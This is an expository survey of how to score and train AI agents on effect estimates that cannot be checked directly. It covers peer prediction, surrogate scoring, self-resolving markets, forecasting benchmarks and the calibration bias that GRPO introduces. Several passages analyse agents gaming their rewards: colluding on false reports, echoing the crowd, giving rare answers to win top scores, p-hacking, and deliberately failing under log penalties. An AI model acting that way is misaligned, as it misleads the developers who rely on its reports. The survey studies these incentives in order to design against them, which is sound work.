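Some effects will never be measured. Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods for such cases, which score people by comparing their reports with other people's, and considers the evidence too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. A proper score based on real outcomes makes honesty each agent's best strategy whatever the others do. When rewards depend instead on other agents' reports, honesty is at most an equilibrium, meaning that it is best for each agent if the others are honest too.

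The simplest method is to reward agents for giving the same answer, but this discourages them from using private knowledge. Lehmann gives the example of a game in which two players earn points when they label a picture with the same word. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx has an incentive to write "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species. Similarly, an agent that finds a coding error behind the usual estimate of 0.24, and now believes the effect is 0.05, has an incentive to report 0.24 if it expects the other agents to have missed the error.

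Scoring each report against the average or median of the others can work better if the agents think the crowd knows more than they do. Lehmann describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues with 1,284 online participants and ten forecasting tasks. Some participants earned more for predicting the forecasts of a separate team of highly skilled forecasters. These participants were more accurate than those without an incentive, and slightly less accurate than those who earned more for predicting the real outcomes, though the latter difference was not statistically significant. But the skilled team had good reason to be accurate because its own reward depended on the real outcomes, and agents that only predict each other lack that incentive.

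Peer prediction tries to reward information instead of agreement. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A separate model, the "expert", estimates how likely agent t's answer is before and after it reads agent s's answer. Agent s then earns

log Pr(answer of t | answer of s) − log Pr(answer of t),

summed over the other agents and experts. An answer that everyone could have guessed earns nothing, because it doesn't change the expert's estimate. Suppose two agents analyse separate trials of the same tutoring programme, each with 400 pupils, and the expert knows how effects and sampling errors usually vary. An honest estimate earns 0.14 on average, and a made-up one loses 0.19.

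Qiu and colleagues prove that if all agents and experts share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium under peer prediction, and no other equilibrium has a higher expected reward. They also prove an approximate version for agents with different priors, which requires a large pool of participants and experts with priors drawn from the same population. In their experiments, training on peer prediction scores recovered most of the truthfulness that a model with 8 billion parameters had lost through malicious fine-tuning, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters.

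Other equilibria remain possible. If every agent reversed the sign of its estimate, each report would predict the others as well as before. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which people repeatedly played a simple peer prediction game. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, and were less truthful than people on a fixed wage. This was a hard test for the method because collusion was easy and honesty required no work, but copies of one AI model may coordinate more easily than strangers do.

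The guarantees also apply to average scores. Zhang and colleagues show that under one popular mechanism, an agent that always gives the rarest answer lowers its average score but raises its chance of getting the highest possible score. A developer who keeps only top scorers might select such an agent.

### Correcting for a proxy's mistakes

Another approach treats a fallible verdict as a noisy measurement of the truth. Suppose a panel of agents judges whether a tutoring programme adds more than 0.10 SD. The panel wrongly says yes for 20% of programmes below that level (e₀) and wrongly says no for 30% of those above it (e₁). An agent that believes a programme has a 61% chance of exceeding 0.10 SD expects the panel to say yes with a probability of 0.61 × 0.7 + 0.39 × 0.2, or about 50%. If a proper score is applied to the panel's verdict without correction, the agent maximises its expected score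 by reporting about 50% instead of 61%.

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, adjust the score so that the panel's mistakes cancel out on average. Let S(p, 1) be the proper score of a report p if the true answer is yes, and S(p, 0) if it is no. The following scores have the required property:

panel says yes: [(1 − e₀) · S(p, 1) − e₁ · S(p, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

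panel says no: [(1 − e₁) · S(p, 0) − e₀ · S(p, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

With Brier's rule and a report of 61%, these come to −0.020 and −0.460. If the effect is above 0.10 SD, the panel says yes 70% of the time, and the average is 0.7 × (−0.020) + 0.3 × (−0.460) = −0.152, which is the agent's Brier score against the truth, −(1 − 0.61)². The average also equals the Brier score against the truth when the effect is below 0.10 SD, so the agent again does best by reporting 61%.

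The correction needs accurate error rates for the panel, and it assumes that, for a given true answer, the panel's mistakes are independent of the agent's. A panel that uses the same faulty code as the agent violates this assumption. The divisor also shrinks as the panel gets worse, so scores become highly variable when the panel's error rates add up to nearly 1.

Liu and Chen's method estimates the agents' error rates from their own reports. It requires many tasks, each given to three agents, and an evaluator who knows which answer is more common overall. On seven sets of human judgements, the resulting scores ranked reports in much the same order as scores based on the truth. But agents that share a mistake agree with each other, which makes their error rates look low. Estimating the rates from a few randomly audited claims avoids this problem.

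### Markets that end with a forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, let agents report one after another, each seeing all the earlier forecasts. After every report, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last few agents receive a flat fee, and everyone else's payment depends on the final forecast. Suppose an agent changes the probability of a yes answer from q₀ to q and the final forecast is r. The agent earns

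r · ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

If an agent raises the forecast from 50% to 61% and the final forecast is 70%, it gains 0.065. If the final forecast is back at 50%, it loses 0.025. The formula is an ordinary log score with the final forecast in place of the outcome. An agent that updates its beliefs rationally can't predict which way new evidence will move them, so it expects the final forecast to equal its own belief on average. Reporting that belief honestly is then its best strategy, provided that enough agents with new information follow to cancel the effect of any attempt to mislead them.

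Srinivasan and colleagues name estimating the causal effects of policies as a possible use of their method. Their proof assumes that agents start from the same prior, reason rationally and don't mind risk. It also assumes that each agent's information is independent of the others' once the true answer is fixed. Agents that analyse data on the same 400 pupils don't meet this last assumption, because they all share whatever error the lottery produced.

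### When agreement comes from shared habits

This lack of independence can make peer scores useless as a measure of accuracy. In the example with two separate trials, an honest estimate scored 0.14 under peer prediction. If both agents analyse the same trial, and their choice of methods shifts the estimates by only about 0.02 SD, each scores 1.62, more than 11 times as much, although the estimates are no closer to the true effect. Averaging the estimates of 150 such agents would still leave the trial's standard error of 0.10 SD.

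Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents the same ten years of trading data on a large US stock fund and asked six questions, such as whether daily trading volume had changed. For volume, 90 agents measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year, while 60 counted shares and found a decline of nearly 5% a year. Within each group, the middle half of the estimates spanned at most 0.25 percentage points. Most of the disagreement arose because the question didn't define volume. When the instructions defined the measure, as they did for the gap between buying and selling prices, all 150 agents found a decline of similar size.

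The two models in the study also had consistent styles. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used autocorrelation, while every agent running Claude Opus 4.6 used the variance ratio. Scoring an agent against copies of itself would therefore reward its model's habits. Both models are now several versions old, and newer ones may have different habits, but copies of any one model probably share theirs.

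Gao and Xiao then had other AI agents review each report. Many agents changed their analysis in response, but the spread of estimates stayed about the same. Next, each agent saw the five reports with the highest ratings. Among agents that used the same kind of measure, the spread fell by 80 to 99% on several questions. It grew on two others because those reports introduced new methods that agents applied inconsistently.

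The agents seem to have imitated the reports without judging them. The five reports used three different measures of volume, and 91% of the agents switched measures after reading them, including 78 that moved from dollars to shares and 41 that moved from shares to dollars. Gao and Xiao conclude that the later estimates were no more "correct" than the earlier ones. An evaluator who scored agents by their distance from the group's median would have seen their scores improve greatly on some questions, even though the agents had no new data.

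Peer scores make more sense for agents that run different models on different datasets and answer a precisely defined question. Even then, a few audits are needed to check whether the agents agree because they are right.

### What to pay now and what to hold back

Under a proper scoring rule, delay alone doesn't give an agent a reason to misreport its estimates. Even if the agent values a reward in two years at half as much as one today, honest estimates still maximize its expected reward. Delay is a practical problem because a developer has to choose between agents now, and the model that made a forecast may no longer be in use when a two-year replication finishes.

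Developers can reward some kinds of good work immediately. Testing an agent's estimates on pupils whose data it hasn't seen exposes overfitting, and planting effects of known size in the data exposes coding errors and false precision. Usually only a replication can show whether the original study had a hidden bias or whether tutoring works in another district. Giving the entire reward before then would be a mistake, because an agent could neglect everything that only the replication can check.

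One compromise is to give a provisional reward and correct it later. The evaluator first scores the report P against an interim value z, such as the result from the hidden pupils, and gives the agent S(P, z). When the replication result y arrives, the evaluator adds the correction S(P, y) − S(P, z). The total is S(P, y), so an agent that values both rewards equally does best by honestly reporting what it expects the replication to show. A model that finishes training before the correction arrives can't learn from it, so the provisional score determines its behaviour.

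Sometimes the provisional value becomes final. Lehmann recounts that the organisers of a prediction market on Many Labs 2, a large replication project in psychology, settled it at the final prices because the replications took far longer than planned. No traders objected. But they had expected real outcomes to decide their payments, so the episode doesn't show that traders would be honest if they knew in advance that prices would settle the market.

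When an effect takes decades to appear, a method called choice-matching scores agents on forecasts of an earlier outcome. Suppose the district wants to know whether tutoring will raise pupils' earnings at age 40. Each agent answers that question and also forecasts next May's test scores. Its reward depends on how accurately it and the agents who gave the same earnings answer forecast the test scores. An agent that believes tutoring will raise earnings has an incentive to say so if it expects the agents who share that belief to make the best test forecasts.

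This fails when the two questions have no clear connection. In a Warsaw survey that Lehmann describes, researchers paired people's willingness to pay for solar panels with their spending on reforestation. Only 54% of respondents thought the two went together, and 25% expected the opposite.

If a replication never takes place, the right response depends on the reason. If a flood closes the schools, the evaluator can void the score, because the flood has nothing to do with the agent's report or the effect of tutoring. But voiding the score is harmful when bad results cause the cancellation. Lehmann mentions an analyst who will be paid only if her company survives, so she has every reason to report no risk of bankruptcy. If the district abandons a replication whenever the effect turns out to be below 0.05 SD, it repeats the mistake of checking only large effects, and an agent that believes the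 effect is 0.12, with an SD of 0.071, maximizes its expected score by reporting 0.14, with an SD of 0.056. The district can prevent this by committing the money for the whole replication before it sees any results. If it has to stop early anyway, scoring the agent against the data collected so far is usually better than voiding the score, although stopping because of poor results still introduces some bias.

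## How accurate are AI systems' effect estimates when checked against later results?

Testing models on planned studies avoids most of the leakage risk that comes with old replications. Researchers often file a pre-registration, a public description of the treatment, the sample and the outcomes they will measure, long before they have results. A model can forecast the effects from this description, and an evaluator can score the forecast when the paper comes out.

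The economist Eva Vivalt tested six models this way in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, dated November 2026. She found papers whose results first appeared in 2026 and traced them to their entries in two public registries. Nearly all reported randomised experiments, on subjects such as AI tutoring, discrimination by nursing homes and adherence to HIV medication.

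Claude Opus 5 turned each plan into numerical questions and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them, both without seeing the results. One question was how many percentage points a group of pricing offers would add to the chance that a shop visitor buys something. The models wrote 14,103 questions, but most had no matching number in the eventual paper. After Vivalt removed poor matches and results that she couldn't convert into standard deviations, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained.

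The models answered without web access or other tools. Each gave a mean and several quantiles, under instructions to allow for both sampling error and its own uncertainty about the effect. They were therefore predicting the estimate the paper would report, not the true effect.

Each model was tested only on papers released after its developer's reported training cutoff. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were eligible for all 36 papers, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 for the 32 released from February onwards. GPT-6 Astra, with a cutoff of 30 April, was eligible for 21 papers with 862 questions.

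### Errors compared with two simple baselines

The table compares all six models on those 21 papers. Vivalt averaged the squared errors within each paper and weighted every paper equally. In the last column, the sampling variance of the results is subtracted, which was possible for 538 questions from 19 papers.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | After subtracting sampling variance |
|---|---|---|
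| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0149 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 0.0162 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0160 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |

Astra's error was 47% below that of always predicting zero, and 39% below that of predicting the average of the other papers. The second baseline is fairly hard to beat because it uses results that nobody could have known when the forecasts were due. Noise in the results makes the models' lead look smaller than it is. On the 538 questions in the last column, Astra's advantage over the zero forecast is 50% before the noise is subtracted and 62% after.

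A trial like the tutoring one, with n pupils in two equal groups, has a sampling variance of 4/n. For effects like these, Astra's predictions from reading the plan, with an error of 0.0145, were therefore as accurate as a small trial of about 275 pupils. Always predicting zero, which requires no reading, was as accurate as a very small trial of about 105.

Most forecasts were closer than these averages suggest. Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, and its average error was 0.098 SD. If the errors followed a single bell curve with the same mean squared error, the median would be about 0.10 SD, so the errors must include many small misses and a few very large ones.

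The five newer models are hard to tell apart, and only GPT-5.1 was clearly worse. The five models' errors on the 21 papers differ by at most 0.0022, while repeating the same prompts changed Fable 5's error on its 32 papers by 0.0027.

The model made all of these forecasts before it saw any data, which is a different task from analysing a dataset. A forecaster has no p-values to search through and no analysis code to get wrong. A model that forecasts well from a plan could still run 300 specifications on the pupils' records and report the most impressive result, so accurate forecasts are not evidence that it won't p-hack.

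It measures the prior belief an agent would bring to the data. If that prior has a typical error of 0.12 SD (the square root of 0.0145), combining it with the trial of 400 pupils reduces the agent's uncertainty from 0.10 SD with the trial alone to about 0.077 SD. A developer could also use such a forecast as the question-specific baseline.

### How well the intervals held up

The 10th and 90th percentiles of each forecast form an 80% interval. For five of the six models, these intervals contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the reported results, and the differences from 80% could be due to chance. GPT-5.1's intervals contained only 65.3%, which is too far below 80% to be due to chance.

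A forecaster could also reach 80% by giving the same interval every time. But the models' errors were generally larger where their intervals were wider, so the widths were informative about individual questions. This is probably partly due to sample size. If a plan describes a small study, the estimate is likely to be noisy, which justifies a wider interval even if the underlying effect is easy to predict.

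Vivalt reports coverage and width but no interval score or CRPS, so the results don't show how much better the models' distributions are than a fixed distribution with the same coverage.

Forecast widths can affect funding decisions. If a funder picked the top 10% of interventions by the forecast's 90th percentile instead of its mean, 21% to 40% of the choices would change, depending on the model. Some of those changes would favour interventions with noisier studies rather than more promising programmes.

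### Few papers, and selected ones

The 1,459 questions provide less evidence than their number suggests, because questions from the same paper share a sample and a treatment. Two papers, on newspaper subscriptions in Brazil and admissions to American nursing homes, supply 594 of Astra's 862 questions. Weighting papers equally keeps those two from dominating the average, but the comparison is then based on only 21 papers.

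Both of those plans also included pilot findings. The nursing-home plan reported racial differences of 11 to 20 percentage points in the homes' responses. Astra still beat the zero forecast when Vivalt dropped every paper with pilot findings. On the remaining 251 questions, Astra's error was 0.023, compared with 0.044 for the zero forecast.

A few papers account for much of the error. When one paper is left out at a time, Astra's error ranges from 0.018 to 0.022, which implies that a single paper contributes roughly a fifth of the total. The baselines can be even more sensitive. Without the four papers released in January, the error of always predicting zero falls from 0.086 to 0.054, while GPT-5.5's stays at about 0.03. GPT-5.5 evidently predicted some very large effects, but how far it leads the zero baseline depends on whether the sample includes them.

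Leakage remains possible, although Vivalt took several steps to guard against it. She searched seminar abstracts, slides and news reports for earlier disclosures of results, and excluded any paper with one. She also asked the models whether they remembered a result. They flagged none of the papers she kept but recognised some she had excluded. Leaked results should produce suspiciously accurate forecasts, so she removed each model's best-forecast papers, up to about half of the sample. The models still forecast the remaining papers' results more accurately than the average of those papers did.

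Selection bias is harder to rule out because only about one question in ten survived the matching and screening, and the surviving ones concern outcomes that the researchers specified clearly and chose to report. Studies with longer plans tended to be easier to forecast, and a vague proposal from a school district might give a model much less information.

Astra's advantage over meta-analysis also shrinks when effect sizes are made comparable. In an older collection of development studies, predicting each study's result from other studies of the same intervention and outcome gave a mean squared error of 0.095, more than four times Astra's. But effects in that collection were larger. After Vivalt rescaled them to match the 21 recent papers, the error fell to 0.035 and the difference from Astra was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12).

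### Right order, wrong size

Earlier studies mostly tested whether models could predict which effects would be larger. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts with the results of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's combined forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the actual effects, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

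Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, tested this on a much larger scale, using 70 pre-registered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would answer under each condition, then took the difference between conditions as its prediction, rather than asking it for the effect directly.

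These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so memorisation can't explain it. Across 606 effects in 15 "megastudies", which test many treatments at once, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

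However, GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects, and correlation doesn't measure this kind of error. If an agent always reports exactly double the true effect, its estimates correlate perfectly with the true effects. But each of its errors is as large as the effect itself, so its mean squared error is the same as that of an agent that always reports zero, and it would be higher if the agent overestimated by more than a factor of two.

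Shrinking every estimate can correct a consistent exaggeration, but recent models' estimates seem to need little shrinking. Vivalt fitted lines to forecasts and results for the 21 papers and found slopes of 0.86 to 0.90 for Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Astra; the ideal slope is 1. The slopes may be this close to 1 because the models are newer, or because she asked them for the effect itself instead of having them simulate participants.

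Simulating individual answers accurately also doesn't guarantee accurate effect estimates. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compared models on cross-national experiments about climate beliefs and behaviour. The models predicted individual answers about equally well, with average errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, but some estimated treatment effects much less accurately than others. Choosing the prompt that best reproduced individual answers made the effect estimates worse. A realistic simulation of pupils' test scores would therefore be poor evidence that a model can predict how tutoring affects those scores.

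### Human forecasters exaggerate too

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed the first 100 projects on a website where researchers collect predictions of their results before releasing them. The projects drew 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results by the time of the analysis. On average, the forecasters expected larger effects than the studies found, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics did slightly better than other forecasters, while expertise in the study's field made no difference.

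People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate, whereas the models' errors tended to be larger when they were less confident and gave wider intervals. These results are not directly comparable, because the first is a comparison between people and the second is a comparison of one model's forecasts across questions. A person who is overconfident in general might still know which of two studies is harder to predict.

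The team behind the Social Science Prediction Platform website recommends averaging forecasts, even if there are only a few, and shrinking them towards realistic benchmarks. Both steps would also suit AI agents, as long as the agents aren't all copies of one model.

Vivalt's 2026 test had no human forecasters, so it can't show whether the newest models beat people on the same questions. Lippert's and Ashokkumar's teams compared GPT-4 directly with people and found them about equally accurate, but GPT-4 is several generations old.

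### Predicting whether a claim will replicate

Results were less encouraging for predicting whether published claims would hold up. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) allowed any automated method, including language models. Teams received each claim's text and, where available, its effect size and p-value, along with hundreds of past replication outcomes for training. They gave a probability that each new claim would replicate. The organisers scored these probabilities with Brier's rule, under which answering 50% every time gives a penalty of 0.25.

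| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Claims that replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate, lowest-rated fifth | Replication rate, highest-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 52% | 0 | 4 points below the highest-rated fifth | about half |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 55% | 15 | 33% | 78% |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 46% | 8 | 29% | 61% |

These counts use each team's best entry, which slightly overstates the teams' performance, yet no team in the first round did better than predicting 50% for every claim. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, measures how often a model rates a claim that replicated above one that didn't. The median rose from 0.53 in the first round, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, to 0.66 in the second.

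To explain the third round, the Center for Open Science splits the Brier penalty into three parts:

penalty = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution.

Uncertainty is r(1 − r), where r is the share of claims that replicate, and it was close to 0.25 in every round. Resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate claims that replicate from claims that don't, fell only modestly in the third round. Calibration seems to have been the larger problem, since claims with the highest stated probabilities replicated much less often than predicted.

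The third set of claims came from a different project, on health behaviour, and had a lower replication rate. The teams had seen the earlier outcomes and may have expected the old rate to continue.

With 41 claims, luck also affects the average penalty. A forecaster who always says 70% or 30%, and is right 70% of the time, has an expected penalty of 0.21, but chance would typically move the average by about 0.03. The Center for Open Science wants models to score below 0.20 consistently before anyone relies on them, and a shift of 0.03 is more than half the distance between the baseline and that target.

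The contrast with Vivalt's results may be partly due to differences in the questions. Her studies mix outcomes that a treatment changes directly with ones it could barely affect, and a well-read forecaster can often tell which is which. Claims chosen for replication have usually passed a significance test already, which removes many of the easy cases. Scoring replication as yes or no also ignores the size of the replicated effect, so an agent gets no credit for correctly predicting that an effect will shrink by half.

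### Why were intervals so much worse on estimation puzzles?

Epstein and colleagues found the 65% coverage for nominal 99% intervals using FermiEval, their October 2025 benchmark of puzzles from a school science competition. One puzzle asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a power of ten, in this case 10¹³. The team gave 500 puzzles to small, inexpensive models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

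Requesting a higher confidence level hardly changed how often the intervals contained the right answer. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained 63% of the answers at a nominal 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it had access to only a random slice of its own probability distribution. Coverage would then level off at the size of that slice, whatever confidence level the prompt requests. They present this as an assumption that fits the data and haven't shown that it describes what happens inside a model.

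The difference is at least partly due to newer models. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 answered the same 1,459 questions in Vivalt's test with the same prompt, and only GPT-5.1's intervals were clearly too narrow. GPT-5.1 also ran at a lower reasoning setting than the other two, although it was the highest GPT-5.1 offers. That probably matters less, because lowering the setting for the other models changed their squared errors by less than 10%, though Vivalt doesn't report how it affected coverage.

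How a developer obtains the interval also affects its coverage. When Epstein and colleagues built intervals from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to possible answers, instead of asking it to state a range, coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels. So the probabilities reflected more uncertainty than the stated intervals did. At the 90% level, however, the average interval score got worse, from 27.9 to 33.3, because the better coverage didn't make up for the extra width. Vivalt tried two other prompts, one built around comparable past studies and one around a mixture of scenarios. Neither consistently improved forecast accuracy.

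The tasks also differ in difficulty. Most effects of social programmes lie within a few tenths of an SD of zero, so a model can give a sensible interval from this fact alone. The puzzles have no typical answer to start from, and one wrong step can make the estimate wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Finally, an 80% interval is an easier test than a 99% interval. If a model's intervals contain about 65% of outcomes whatever level the prompt requests, it falls 34 points short at 99% but only 15 points short at 80%. GPT-5.1's shortfall on economic effects was almost exactly 15 points. Neither study gave the same models both kinds of question at both levels, so nobody can say how much each factor contributes. For a research agent, the tails remain untested, because good coverage at 80% doesn't show that a newer model's 98% intervals are wide enough.

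## What happens when a proper score is used to train a model?

Under a proper score, the honest report has the highest expected reward. Reinforcement learning moves a language model towards high-scoring answers by trial and error, without the model calculating expected rewards before it answers. In a common version, the model answers the same question several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ. The grader scores every answer against the same outcome, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score to get that answer's "advantage". It then changes the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

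Suppose a model gives the three reports on the tutoring programme from the earlier comparison, and the later study finds 0.05 SD:

| Report (mean, SD) | Log score | Advantage under the log score | Advantage under CRPS (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12, 0.071 | 1.24 | +15.0 | +0.077 |
| 0.24, 0.10 | −0.42 | +13.3 | −0.017 |
| 0.24, 0.02 | −42.1 | −28.3 | −0.060 |

Training on the log score reinforces the face-value report of 0.24 almost as much as the better report of 0.12, because both score far higher than the falsely precise report. Training on CRPS reinforces only the best report. The problem with the log score fades once training has made falsely precise reports rare. In a group containing only the other two reports, the log score gives the better report an advantage of +0.83 and the face-value report an advantage of −0.83.

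Anything that depends only on the outcome cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's average score. This includes the score of a baseline forecast, the arbitrary zero point of the log score and the sampling variance that noise adds to squared error. A baseline therefore affects this kind of training only if the agent, rather than the developer, chooses the questions, because the answers in one group may then concern different programmes.

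### Dividing by the spread

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training algorithm, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This makes the adjustments about equally large for every question. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that this division can remove the incentive a proper score gives the model to report honest estimates.

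Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict the results of experiments with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. For each question, the model estimated the probability, from 1% to 99%, that turning down one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in a cell. It received the log score as its reward. The researchers then sorted the forecasts into ten bins and averaged the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. This calibration error was 0.292 after training with GRPO, and 0.036 when they left out GRPO's division by the spread of the rewards. It was 0.040 with RLOO and 0.038 with PPO, which also don't divide by the spread.

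All four models were right 67 or 68% of the time when a forecast above 50% counted as a "yes", so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen almost no difference between them. The GRPO model's error of 0.292 was measured late in training, after its reward on validation questions had begun to fall, and would probably have been smaller if training had stopped earlier. In a simpler simulation with 20 categories of yes-or-no questions, GRPO ended at the most extreme forecasts available, 1% for every category in which "yes" was the less common answer and 99% for the others.

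A group of two forecasts shows the cause. Suppose the true chance of a "yes" is 70%, and the model samples forecasts of 69% and 71%. If the answer is "yes", the higher forecast has the better log score by 0.029. If the answer is "no", the lower one is better by 0.067. Weighted by how often they occur, the two gaps are equal (0.7 × 0.029 = 0.3 × 0.067 = 0.020), so the score favors neither forecast on average and gives no incentive to move up or down.

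Dividing by the spread gives the better forecast an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap between their scores. The higher forecast scores better 70% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.4 and training raises the model's forecasts. The same thing happens when the forecasts reach 80% and 95%, so they stop rising only at the top of the scale.

For larger groups, Bereket and Leskovec approximate the average advantage of a forecast f as

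(p/σ₁) · (r(f, 1) − μ₁) + ((1 − p)/σ₀) · (r(f, 0) − μ₀),

where p is the true chance of a "yes" and r(f, 1) and r(f, 0) are the scores of f after a "yes" and a "no". The group's scores have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ after a "yes", and μ₀ and σ₀ after a "no". Without σ₁ and σ₀, the formula gives the correct advantage. While the forecasts are still spread evenly over the whole scale, σ₁ and σ₀ are about equal and the division does little harm. As the forecasts gather above 50%, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁, which shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. The forecasts then rise further and make the imbalance worse.

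Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias for the Brier score and expect, but don't prove, the same for other strictly proper scores. The example with a group of two supports this, since the division turns any gap between the scores into +1 and −1, whichever proper score is used. The bias arises because the denominator depends on the outcome, which is also why skill scores are improper.

The division would distort effect-size reports too, though less severely. Suppose the sampled reports all have the right mean and differ slightly in their stated SD. Under the log score, a slightly narrower report scores higher whenever the later value lies within one stated SD of the mean. If the stated SD is honest, this happens 68% of the time, but the narrower report's larger losses in the other 32% offset its gains. The division makes gains and losses equally large, so training narrows the reports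 until a slightly narrower one would score higher only half the time. An agent whose honest SD is 0.10 would end up stating 0.067, and its 90% intervals would contain 73% of later values. Under CRPS, it would state 0.081 and its intervals would contain 82%.

The simplest remedy is to leave out the division. A developer who uses CRPS and doesn't want noisy studies to dominate training can instead divide each score by the study's standard error, which is known before the later data arrive.

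### Five proper scores and one model

Even without the division, the choice of score can affect what a model learns. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B with five strictly proper scores. The training set had 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, each with only the information available before the event. The model answered each question eight times. Turtel and colleagues left out a common penalty for drifting from the original model, because it would make the model trade some forecast quality for similarity to its old answers.

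Besides the log score and Brier's rule, they used the spherical score, which is p/√(p² + (1 − p)²) when an event forecast with probability p happens. The other two scores come from the "beta" family, which lets a developer concentrate the penalty on part of the probability scale. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasises probabilities near 50%. The table shows the results on 965 new questions. "Ranking" is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't.

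| Score used in training | Log score (higher is better) | Brier penalty | Calibration error | Ranking | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log | −0.513 | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| spherical | −0.527 | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
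| none (original model) | −0.559 | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

Training lowered the Brier penalty under every score, and the trained models used low probabilities much more often than the original model did, which suits these questions because only 28.5% resolved as "yes". But Beta(8,8) barely improved calibration, probably because it hardly penalizes errors near 0% and 100%. With both scores on the same scale, a forecaster who believes 5% and says 20% loses about 21 times as much under the Brier score as under Beta(8,8). Saying 5% is still the best forecast under Beta(8,8), but a model that learns from a limited number of samples gets very little signal to learn this.

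The differences among the other four are small, and the table shows only one training run per score. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions with three runs each. This time the log-trained models did slightly better on the Brier penalty, averaging 0.1651 against 0.1662 for the Brier-trained models, and the two groups tied on the ranking measure. The log-trained models still had lower average calibration error, 0.043 against 0.066, although the worst of them was less well calibrated than the best Brier-trained model. Every log-trained model beat every Brier-trained one on the log score.

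In a statistical model of the forecasts, training with Brier's rule also led to answers that drew on more information about the events, while training with the log score led to answers with less random scatter. This pattern held in the repeated runs. Scatter matters less when a developer combines several answers. With the median of five answers, the Brier-trained model from the table had a lower Brier penalty than the log-trained one (0.161 against 0.163) and ranked events better (0.771 against 0.752).

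Turtel and colleagues limited probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the log score could not fall below about −6.9. Their results may not carry over to a log score without those limits, or to effect sizes reported as bell curves, where a single overconfident answer can score −42.

### Training an answer and its confidence together

Many tasks also require the model to choose an answer. As described earlier, Damani and colleagues pay 1 point for a correct answer and subtract the squared error of the stated confidence. Their proof covers any reward of the form

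reward = λc − S(q, c),

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the stated confidence, S is a proper penalty and λ is the payment for being correct. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the agent honestly states p, the expected reward changes with p at the rate

λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)].

The agent prefers answers that are more likely to be correct only if this slope is never negative. For Brier's rule, the bracket is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For the log penalty, the bracket is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. With λ = 1, the expected reward falls as p rises from 0 to 27%, which is why a deliberate failure could have a higher expected reward than an uncertain finding in the earlier example.

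Raising λ shrinks the problem quickly. With λ = 10, a deliberate error scores better than an answer only if that answer has less than about a 0.01% chance of being correct, compared with 65% in that example. Limiting probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, as Turtel's team did, removes the problem once λ is at least 6.9.

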